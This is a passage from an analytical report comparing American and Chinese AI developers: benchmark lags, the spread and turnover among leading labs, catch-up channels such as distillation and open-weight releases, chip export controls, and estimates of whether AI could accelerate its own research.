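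Developers also choose which results to publish. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report, V4 Pro was about as good as American models released two months earlier, not eight. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and some were private, so no developer could have trained on those questions. Epoch AI warns that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, and suggests that developers of open-weight models may work harder at improving public scores.

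The estimates disagree less when they cover the same model. On the ECI, V4 Pro scored 149.2, just below the 150.0 that GPT-5 had reached eight and a half months earlier, so the ECI and CAISI estimates agree for this model. But Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, scored 151.0, which put it only five months behind. CAISI called V4 Pro the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, which was not necessarily the most capable one available.

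The choice of date can matter just as much. OpenAI announced its model o3 in December 2024 and released it in April 2025. If a follower matched o3, its lag would be almost four months longer measured from the announcement than from the release.

Developers may use a model privately for longer still. From 24 February 2026, Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview, which scaling01 estimates at about 161 on the ECI. On 5 March, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, the first public model to score higher than Kimi K3 later did. Measuring Kimi K3's lag from the date Anthropic's staff gained access, rather than from GPT-5.4 Pro's release, adds only nine days. Unreleased models unknown outside the company could add more. Unreleased models matter most for the forward-looking lag. If the Chinese trend up to July 2026 continues, Chinese models will reach Mythos Preview's estimated score about 11 months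 after its launch in April.

### Kimi K3 on different tests

Kimi K3 was probably the most capable Chinese model when Moonshot announced it in July 2026. On 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three competitors had come out within the previous seven weeks. But scaling01 notes that 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agentic work (tasks with many steps and tools). None tested hacking or the use of very long documents, and few tested serious mathematics.

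The Artificial Analysis index, which puts Kimi K3 less than two months behind, gives 58 percent of its weight to agentic tasks and short programming problems. scaling01 regards it as a measure of everyday usefulness. scaling01 had to calculate a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for Kimi K3 from the few results available. Epoch AI later put the score at 157.3, which still falls between the American frontier models of February and March 2026 and leaves the lag at four to five months.

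*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. The British and American evaluators disabled the safeguards on closed American models so that refusals would not lower the scores. In one benchmark, models had to turn known flaws in a web browser's code into working attacks. The strongest American models gained full control in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Another test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, and the strongest American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of its ten attempts, and it outperformed GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model for hacking a month earlier.

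McGuire cites this assessment for a lag of about six months in hacking, but its text gives no figure in months. He may have estimated the lag from its chart of American progress, which would be imprecise because Kimi K3's position on the chart is based only on the 41 browser tasks.

### How eight points became four months

Epoch AI's two figures for the open-weight lag in 2026, 8 points and four months, seem inconsistent. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes nearly seven months to advance 8 points.

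Most of the difference comes from how Epoch AI defines catching up. Because the scores are uncertain, it recalculates the index many times from random samples of the test results, and it counts an open model as level with an older closed one if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of these samples. An open model can therefore count as level when it is probably still worse. If the open model's estimated score has to be strictly higher, the lag rises to six months. The remaining difference of about a month is within the margin of error, because the 90 percent range for the gap is 7 to 11 points, and at 14 points a year, 7 points take six months.

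Kimi K2.6 illustrates the effect. In the data for this study it scored 151.6, 1.9 points below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released five months earlier. If that difference and the 2.6 points between Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.2 Pro both count as ties, the first model clearly ahead is GPT-5.3 Codex, and the lag falls to two and a half months. An open model may have reached the same level after four months, but six months is the better estimate.

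The gap in points between two models can also change, because scores change when Epoch AI adds new results. GPT-5.5 Pro was 7.8 points ahead of Kimi K2.6 in the May data and 10.7 points ahead by September.

### Is the lag shrinking?

The three- and four-month averages cannot show whether the open-weight lag is growing, because the first covers almost three years and the second five months. A better test is to track the Chinese lag over time with one set of scores, as the table below does with the ECI scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026. Under the strict rule, the lag starts when an American model first scored higher than the best Chinese model. Under the one-point rule, which Epoch AI used for its seven-month average, it starts when an American model first scored more than one point higher.

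| Date | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap in points | Lag in months, strict rule (derived) | Lag in months, one-point rule (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2024 | GPT-4 | Yi-34B | 9.2 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 July 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Qwen2-72B | 4.7 | 16 | 4 |
| 1 January 2025 | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | 9.6 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 July 2025 | o3-pro | DeepSeek-R1 (May) | 5.5 | 6 | 3 |
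| 1 January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8.6 | 9 | 7 |
| 1 July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Qwen3.7-Max | 8.9 | 7 | 7 |
| 13 August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K3 | 5.2 | 5 | 5 |

The two rules differ most in July 2024. Alibaba's Qwen2-72B was 0.9 points below GPT-4, which was almost 16 months old, so it had caught up with GPT-4 under the other rule but not under the strict one. Six months later the gap in points had doubled, because OpenAI's first reasoning models had raised the frontier sharply. But those models were so new that the lag was only four months. A lead in AI can therefore be small in points and long in months, or the reverse, as the models of two accelerating developers predict.

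Averaged over every day, the lag under the one-point rule was about seven months in 2024, four in 2025 and six between January and mid-August 2026. Under the strict rule, it was eleven, five and six. By either rule, the lag fell between 2024 and 2025 but did not fall further in 2026. In the two years to 13 August 2026, the best American score rose by 32.5 points and the best Chinese score by 32.0, so the Chinese developers kept pace with the frontier but did not catch up.

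Other measures show the gap narrowing. UK AISI found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind in hacking through most of 2025 and four to seven months behind in mid-2026. It adds that this trend does not predict whether they will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. scaling01 calculates that Chinese models will overtake American ones in late 2027 if the trends on the Artificial Analysis index continue, but on the ECI the trend lines never cross. Part of the catch-up on the Artificial Analysis index may come from its mix of tasks, because developers can practise for them more easily than for a broad set of hard tests.

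### The spread among leading developers

National comparisons use only the best model from each country, so they provide little evidence about whether developers are converging. A comparison of developers has to select them by their position at the start to avoid the selection error that De Long found in Baumol's work. On 13 August 2024, seven developers had a model within six points of the best ECI score. The table shows their best scores over the next two years.

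| Developer | August 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 130.0 | 144.4 | 162.5 |
| OpenAI | 129.1 | 150.0 | 161.7 |
| Meta | 129.0 | 133.0 | 155.2 |
| Mistral | 127.5 | 135.3 | 142.5 |
| Google | 127.2 | 145.8 | 157.1 |
| Alibaba | 125.3 | 144.8 | 156.4 |
| DeepSeek | 124.6 | 142.0 | 155.2 |
| Standard deviation (derived) | 1.9 | 5.6 | 6.1 |

The spread tripled in the first year and grew slightly in the second. Mistral, a French company, accounts for much of the increase, but without it the standard deviation still rose from 2.0 to 3.0 over the two years. There is also no sign of beta-convergence, in which those who start behind grow faster, though seven developers are too few for a formal test. Alibaba and DeepSeek started furthest behind in 2024 and gained about 31 points each, while Anthropic and OpenAI each gained between 32 and 33.

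By mid-August 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were the only American companies still ahead of the Chinese ones, with scores of about 162. Google, xAI and Meta scored between 155 and 157.5, as did the Chinese companies Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Google's best score came from one of its smaller Flash models, so it may understate what the company could do.

### Changes of leader

If an early lead in AI reinforced itself strongly, the same developer should stay in front. Since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, the highest ECI score had changed hands nine times by June 2026:

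| Date | New leader | Model |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus |
| April 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-mini |
| March 2025 | Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 |
| November 2025 | Google | Gemini 3 Pro |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 |

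This count exaggerates how open the race was. OpenAI led for 86 percent of the period, and Google's two leads lasted only 16 and 23 days. In eight of the nine changes, the margins of error of the old and new leaders overlap, so some of those changes may not have happened. Claude 3 Opus, for example, was only 0.3 points ahead of GPT-4. The exception is September 2024, when o1-mini beat the previous best by more than six points. OpenAI then stayed ahead for about six months, long enough for the lead to be valuable, but there is no sign that it was reinforcing itself. Only OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have led since GPT-4.

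The lead within China changed hands even more often. Between May 2024 and July 2026 the top Chinese score passed between DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, 12 times, although some of the margins were again tiny. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American champions with a "rotating cast" of dozens of Chinese developers. CAISI noted in November 2025 that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models at the domestic frontier. China's lag can therefore stay roughly constant even when its leading company falls behind.

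### Who stayed near the frontier and who dropped out

There is some evidence of a club near the frontier with a group of stragglers behind it. Mistral's best model was between three and four months behind the frontier in July 2024, but its best on the ECI in April 2026 was 16 months behind. Stability AI, Databricks, Baichuan, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates all have models from 2023 or early 2024 in Epoch AI's table, but none after May 2024. One of them, 01.AI, made Yi-34B, the best Chinese model at the end of 2023. None of the five is a contender on this measure, though some may still be developing models, since Epoch AI can score only models with enough test results.

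Companies could still join the leading group, or return to it after falling behind. Meta was only one point behind the leader in July 2024, then fell back. By early April 2026, its best model on the index was at a level the frontier had passed almost 19 months earlier. The release of Muse Spark on 8 April cut the lag to less than five months. Meta had presumably been improving its models in private, so the 19-month figure overstates how far behind it was. Moonshot first appears in the table in July 2025, about seven months behind, and a year later it had the best Chinese model. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, joined in July 2026, nine months behind.

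These movements are much faster than those of countries, most of which stayed in the same income group for decades. Two or three years are too few to tell a permanent club from developers at different stages. Developers whose best scores are below 155 are also spread out, from Z.ai at 152, Thinking Machines at 150 and the Chinese company MiniMax at 148 down to the chipmaker Nvidia and Mistral at about 143, so they do not form one distinct group.

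Looking only at today's leading developers makes it seem that scores are converging rapidly. Among the seven developers that were close to the frontier in 2024, the standard deviation of scores rose from 5.6 to 6.1 in a year. Over the same year, it fell from 4.8 to 2.7 among the eight with the highest scores in August 2026, a group that leaves out Mistral and adds Moonshot and xAI.

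## Assessing how AI followers catch up and how leaders slow them

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu) combined. Yet the best Chinese models have stayed within months of the frontier. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how developers with so much less compute could keep up. They can invent better methods, copy their rivals' methods, or use their rivals' models to improve their own. A follower can get close by copying, but it has to invent better methods to get ahead. Each of the three approaches narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader.

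### Published methods and staff

A published method becomes available to every developer at once, but a follower still has to work out which details matter and then train a new model. Epoch AI assumes that training alone takes about three months, during which the leader makes further progress. Leaders also read their followers' papers. Some methods, including the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, favour the leader because they save more compute in larger training runs. Followers that copy methods also still use a lot of compute on research. MiniMax and Z.ai, for example, use much more on experiments than on final training runs.

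Unpublished methods often move with staff. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, explained that a valuable secret about training may be only a few sentences long, and that researchers carry such secrets in their heads when they change jobs. Nobody has measured how much followers gain this way. Researchers also move from followers to leaders, which pay more. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Epoch AI thinks this pay gap is partly why most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay.

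Thieves can take the same secrets. In 2023 a hacker broke into OpenAI's internal messages and copied details of how it develops its technology. Stealing a model's trained parameters would give a follower the whole model, but Toner estimates that the file is several terabytes, so it is harder to smuggle out.

### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

A follower can also gain from knowing that something is possible. On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first reasoning model. OpenAI said that o1 had learned through reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, but did not publish the details of how it had trained the model. DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, a little over four months later, on 20 January 2025. Several other developers also released reasoning models within months of o1.

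Once one developer succeeds, others know that the effort is worth making, an effect Epoch AI compares to the four-minute mile. Similarly, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, even though little about it was public.

Training R1 also took less compute. Epoch AI estimates that it required about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, compared with a guess of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. The guess assumes that OpenAI built o1 on its earlier model GPT-4o and used little additional compute.

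But OpenAI had announced a better model, o3, a month before DeepSeek released R1. At the end of 2025, the best Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3.2, still scored slightly lower than o3 on the ECI, at 146.5 against 147.3. DeepSeek had reproduced the new kind of model in four months, but after a year no Chinese developer had quite matched the next version. One plausible reason is that a follower who knows a method works can do less research, but still needs the chips to apply it on a larger scale.

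In a joint advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) attribute much of DeepSeek's success to distillation, accusing it of training R1 and V3 on the outputs of twelve American models. However, o1 is not on the list, and most of the twelve came out after R1, so they could have contributed only to later versions of R1 and V3. DeepSeek may still have used outputs from older models such as GPT-4o, so the case does not show that knowing o1 worked was enough by itself for DeepSeek to catch up.

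### Open-weight models and distillation

When an open-weight model is released, anyone with suitable chips can use its full capability the same day, though they usually don't get the data or the exact method used to train it. Now that Chinese developers make most of the best open models, downloads mainly help developers who are further behind, and cannot take anyone past the best open model. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* finds that open models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less.

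This channel could close. Alibaba has shown signs of releasing fewer of its models openly, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models.

Distillation lets a follower learn from a closed model as soon as the follower can query it. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges that it judged to be distillation attempts. Distillation needs only a modest amount of text. Researchers have distilled R1 with about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude models. According to the security agencies, Moonshot trained Kimi K3 partly on data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 had come out less than seven weeks before Moonshot announced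 K3, so the data could probably have entered only the last stages of training.

How much a model learns by distillation depends on its size. The table gives results for R1 and three smaller models trained on its outputs. AIME and MATH are mathematics tests, and GPQA is a test of advanced science. Sizes are the number of parameters each model uses to process a token.

| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
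|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, large | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model distilled from R1 kept most of R1's score on MATH but only a little over a third of its score on AIME, which is harder. A follower that can only afford much smaller models would therefore copy the leader's easier skills better than its harder ones.

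The agencies call distillation the core of Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. The agencies infer its importance from the size and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the companies want the data but don't measure how much they gain from it. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* agrees that distillation can speed up catch-up but describes the effect of the campaigns Anthropic reported as very mixed.

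*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), a personal blog post by someone at the AI company Zyphra, argues that the effect of distillation may be limited because distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point. The big gains, it says, come later, when the developer's own reinforcement learning rewards the model for answers that a computer can check. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, disputes the White House's claim that distilled models fall short of the originals, citing the hacking skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1. If a model surpasses its teacher at something, its developer must have added more than the teacher's outputs. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs severalfold, but not tenfold.

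### Why falling costs help more with last year's frontier

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) measured the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. That cost fell 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI reasoning model scored 75 percent on GPQA's hardest set of questions at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score at 0.04 cents a question.

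To see what this does for a follower, suppose the cost of developing a system of any given level also falls 13-fold a year, and the follower has a tenth of the leader's budget. The table measures each system by what it would have cost to develop in year 0.

| Year | Cost of matching the year-0 frontier | Best system the leader can afford (budget 100) | Best system the follower can afford (budget 10) |
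|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 7.7 | 1,300 | 130 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 16,900 | 1,690 |

Within a year the follower can match the old frontier and have money left over. But costs fall for the leader too, so it can always afford a system ten times as expensive as the follower's. Tabarrok (2026) makes the same point about open models in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*. He considers them less of a threat to the leading companies than they appear, because frontier models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance.

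The time lag in this example is

$$\text{lag in years} = \frac{\ln R}{\ln f}$$

where *R* is the leader's budget divided by the follower's, and *f* is the factor by which costs fall each year. With *R* at 10 and *f* at 13, the lag is about 11 months, and it stays there as long as neither number changes. Faster-falling costs shorten the lag but leave the ratio of budgets untouched. If distillation saves the follower three quarters of its costs and the leader nothing, *R* falls to 2.5 and the lag to about four months. A follower with a tenth of the leader's budget could then stay only a few months behind indefinitely.

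These figures are illustrative, because Roodman and Bye measured the price of running models, not the cost of developing them. Estimates of how fast that price falls also vary. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites studies that found declines of about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. At 3.2-fold a year, near the bottom of that range, a follower with a tenth of the leader's budget would be about two years behind.

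The price of a given level of performance also falls more slowly over time, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the decline slows steadily between those points, a tenfold reduction takes about seven months and a hundredfold one about sixteen. Part of the early drop probably comes from companies dropping the premium they charge for a new ability. Lower premiums help customers but don't make the ability cheaper for a rival to develop.

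### How the channels change as the gap grows

A growing gap gives the follower more to copy, but it can also make copying harder.

| Channel | What the follower gets | Likely delay | Effect of a growing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Designs and training techniques | At least one training run | Weakens: many methods need large experiments to test and save most in large training runs |
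| Knowledge that something works | A reason to invest in one approach | 4 to 7 months in the cases above | Holds: the news is as useful to a distant follower, though acting on it may take longer |
| Open-weight models | A finished model | Days | Strengthens for stragglers; does nothing for those who make the best open models |
| Distillation | Training data | Weeks | Weakens: smaller models learn less, and leaders may withhold their best ones |
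| Movement of staff | Unpublished methods and experience | As long as it takes to hire someone | Probably weakens: the leader can pay more, and its methods may need chips the follower lacks |
| Falling costs | Cheaper access to old capabilities | About 11 months with a tenth of the budget | Holds at first, then weakens as the price falls more slowly |

Open-weight models most help the developers that are furthest behind. A developer 16 months behind the frontier, as Mistral was in April 2026, could cut its lag by more than half by building on the best open model. But a leading Chinese developer that fell behind would have to depend mostly on catch-up channels that hold steady or weaken as the gap grows. The evidence for classifying the channels this way is thin, because the leading Chinese developers as a group have not yet fallen far behind.

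### Withheld models and limits on distillation

A leader can make copying harder by restricting access to its models. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview in April 2026, when it judged the model's hacking skills too dangerous for general release. In September, according to the House committee, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. The committee concluded that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in this field. But the five-month lag between the two models is within the range that Britain's AI Security Institute had already measured for open models, so it does not show that followers are catching up faster than before.

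Withholding one model is also less effective if a competitor sells a similar one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was also strong at hacking, and the security agencies report that Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from it by mid-2026. Every frontier developer would have to restrict access to keep a follower from learning through distillation.

Companies can instead try to block distillation while still selling their models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced new safeguards in October 2026, including limits on how users can alter the record of a conversation. The American government had not yet put the accused companies on its export blacklist over distillation. Toner warns that strict measures will also block some legitimate customers, which costs the leader revenue.

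Such limits would probably hurt some followers more than others. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent developers need distillation most, while labs inside large technology companies can use data from the companies' other businesses. It notes that Anthropic had not accused any of the large companies. The agencies later named Alibaba, however. If the new limits work, independent developers such as Moonshot and Z.ai should fall behind Alibaba first.

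### Compute and capital

None of these channels gives the follower chips, and China has far fewer than the United States. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates the capacity of one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. It uses satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and estimates of Huawei's sales to infer which chips are inside. The estimated capacity is equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a margin of error from 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7 percent (roughly 3 to 12 percent) of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world.

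Two sites are too narrow a basis for comparing two countries. Cottier and Bye found two other Chinese sites that may be slightly larger than Horinger, and Chinese developers also rent chips abroad. Chip production is a broader measure. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) expect Huawei to make about a quarter as many AI chips as Nvidia in 2026, each with about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. Nvidia would therefore produce roughly 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

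CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it with less than half of Nvidia's output. This implies a gap of more than 200-fold, so it is much more certain that a shortfall exists than how large it is.

Chips also cost more than most followers can spend. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that its compute spending has been growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the capital cost of the entire Horinger site at $6.4 billion. In the example above, a follower would have to quadruple its budget every year to keep the lag constant. If it only doubled its budget each year, *R* would double annually and the lag would grow by about three months a year.

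### The dispute over export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and also restricts sales of the machines needed to make the densest chips. Supporters argue that these controls lengthen China's lag by limiting how many models Chinese developers can train and how many customers they can serve. If the controls raised *R* in the formula above from 10 to 25, the lag would rise from 11 months to 15. Critics answer that the controls push China to build its own supply, which the United States could not cut off.

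There is good evidence that the controls limit Chinese developers' access to chips. Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek cannot buy the compute it needs. Huawei cannot fill the gap. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home. CFR calculates that exports of three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself until 2028 or 2029.

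Chinese companies have also tried to get American chips despite the export controls. The White House accuses Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand, and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Such evasion weakens the controls, but it also shows that Chinese chips are not yet a full substitute. The $3 billion is less than a third of what Anthropic spends on compute in one quarter.

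Critics can point to the shrinking American lead. Chow (2026) writes in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that some experts put the lead at three years or more when the controls began, while later estimates were in months. (The article appeared in the *South China Morning Post*, which Alibaba owns.) This shows that the controls did not prevent China from catching up, but they may still have slowed it. The shortage may also have made Chinese developers more inventive. Kyle Chan testified to a House committee that they pursue efficiency "largely out of necessity".

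DeepSeek provides the clearest evidence of substitution. TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported in December that the company had published the software it uses to run its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's chips. DeepSeek says this system already handles large-scale user traffic, according to Yicai's *DeepSeek开源生产级昇腾推理代码* (2026). Shan and Patel expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028.

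But running a finished model is easier than training a new one, which requires thousands of chips to work together for months. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years, because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that training on domestic chips has begun. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this claim is plausible.

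Supporters and critics of the controls could be right about different periods. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-speed memory, one of the main bottlenecks, to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Huawei's relative gain of more than sixfold in memory therefore becomes only about a twofold gain in computing power. Until about 2030, the controls probably deprive China of more compute than its own industry can replace. After that, the result depends on whether China can make its own advanced chipmaking machines, which Somala and Bye do not expect before then. A frontier model trained entirely on Chinese chips would be strong evidence that the controls had created an independent rival. A lengthening Chinese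 lag as American data centres grew would favour the controls' supporters.

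## Measuring whether AI speeds up its own development

A shortage of chips may keep a follower several months behind for years. But a short lead compounds by itself only if the leader's AI speeds up the leader's own research. In RAND's simulations, a 100-fold income gap was common when the technology gap reinforced itself and rare when it did not. The strong claim therefore depends most on this feedback. The feedback widens a lead only if better AI speeds up research more than the growing difficulty of finding new ideas slows it down, and too little of the gain leaks to followers to cancel it.

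AI can do a large share of the work without having this effect. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and the other half choosing experiments and waiting for results. If AI wrote all the code instantly, research would go at most twice as fast. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, points out that a strict bottleneck of this kind would also limit how much code the researchers produced. If a company's code output grows many times over, much of the extra code is probably worth less to research than the code its staff wrote before.

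Estimates of how much faster staff would have to work to double the pace of AI progress differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a guess of about five times. Anthropic's estimate, which the post disputes, was about 40 times, or roughly ten times the fourfold gain it had observed. If the pace of progress is proportional to a fixed power of staff speed, a fourfold gain in staff speed makes progress 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's guess and 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate.

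### Returns to software research

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) asked what would happen if AI did all the research on AI software while the stock of chips stayed fixed. Software here means algorithms, training methods, data and the tools around a model. Better software lets the same chips run more or better AI researchers, but each discovery leaves fewer easy ones.

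Their simplest example starts with one AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two months and two papers, the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and progress is slowing down. If it takes only three papers, they need six weeks, and progress is speeding up. At the threshold, each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the one before.

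Eth and Davidson express this with a single number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Each doubling of software then takes

$$2^{\frac{1}{r}-1}$$

times as long as the previous one. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. This is the same condition as increasing returns in the model of two isolated developers, because φ = 2 − 1/*r*. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a month.

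| *r* | φ (derived) | Length of each doubling relative to the one before | Time for a 32-fold improvement (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.00 | 31 months |
| 0.7 | 0.57 | 1.35 | 10 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 5 months |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.71 | 2.8 months |
| 4 | 1.75 | 0.59 | 2.3 months |

Even with *r* at 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in the first ten months before progress slowed. So a burst of progress after a company automates its research would not show that the feedback sustains itself.

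Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. Eth and Davidson rely mainly on a study of image recognition by Epoch AI, which gives a central estimate of 1.4 and a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other fields run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems. For algorithms in general, Eth and Davidson divide a typical improvement of 28 percent a year by growth of about 7 percent a year in the number of programmers, which gives 4. They then adjust for gains that these measures leave out, such as new abilities and improvements made after a model's main training, and reach a best guess of 1 to 4.

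The evidence for that range is weak. Epoch AI used the number of people publishing papers as its count of researchers. It also measured how efficiently developers could train image-recognition systems, but the feedback depends partly on how efficiently they can run AI systems that do research. The lower end of the image-recognition estimate is also below the threshold. *r* must eventually fall to zero as software approaches the best that a given set of chips can do, and nobody knows how far it will have fallen by the time AI can do all the research.

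### The need for experiments

All these estimates come from years in which computing power grew quickly. More chips let researchers run more and larger experiments, so much of the improvement in software may be due to the added chips. Each increase in computing power also let researchers try algorithms that had been useless at smaller scales, which gave them new easy discoveries to make. If the number of chips stopped growing, even a million automated researchers might be slowed by having to share the same machines for their experiments.

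Eth and Davidson reply that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Developers can also learn about large models from small ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power used for GPT-4. AI researchers could check experiments for mistakes before running them, stop them as soon as the result was clear, and concentrate on methods that need little computing power, such as better prompts and tools.

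These replies show that a shortage of chips need not stop progress, but not that progress would keep accelerating. Running a given experiment with less compute helps less if useful experiments also have to get larger. By the time the best models are far larger than today's, researchers may learn little about them from tests on a model the size of GPT-3. Eth and Davidson accept part of the objection and reduce their range for *r* to between 0.5 and 2. Halving *r* has the same effect on the threshold as assuming that twice as many AI researchers, sharing the same chips, would make discoveries only about 40 percent faster. Eth and Davidson estimate a 30 to 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate with fixed hardware.

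Training a new model also takes months, however good the ideas behind it are. Eth and Davidson argue that this would delay an acceleration but not prevent it, because developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten each training run. If the first run took two months and each later run took 90 percent as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. At 75 percent, they would fit into eight months. But efficiency gains used to shorten runs cannot also improve the models, so progress would accelerate less.

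OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides some evidence that chips are already scarce. In August 2026, new security rules restricted work on the company's Astra models, and the computing power used for one kind of experiment on them fell by 59 percent in a week. Experiments on other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing power. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, as one would expect if the supply of chips limited their work. OpenAI also expects that computing power may become a more important limit as AI removes other bottlenecks. Such a limit would weaken the feedback, but it would not help a follower with fewer chips, whose AI researchers could run even fewer experiments.

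### From faster research to a wider lead

Faster research at the leading company is not yet a growing lead, because some of the results reach its rivals. RAND combined Eth and Davidson's scenarios with an allowance for this to get the upper limit for λ*x*, the rate at which a technology gap feeds its own growth:

$$\lambda_x = \theta\,s\,(m-1)\times 1.4$$

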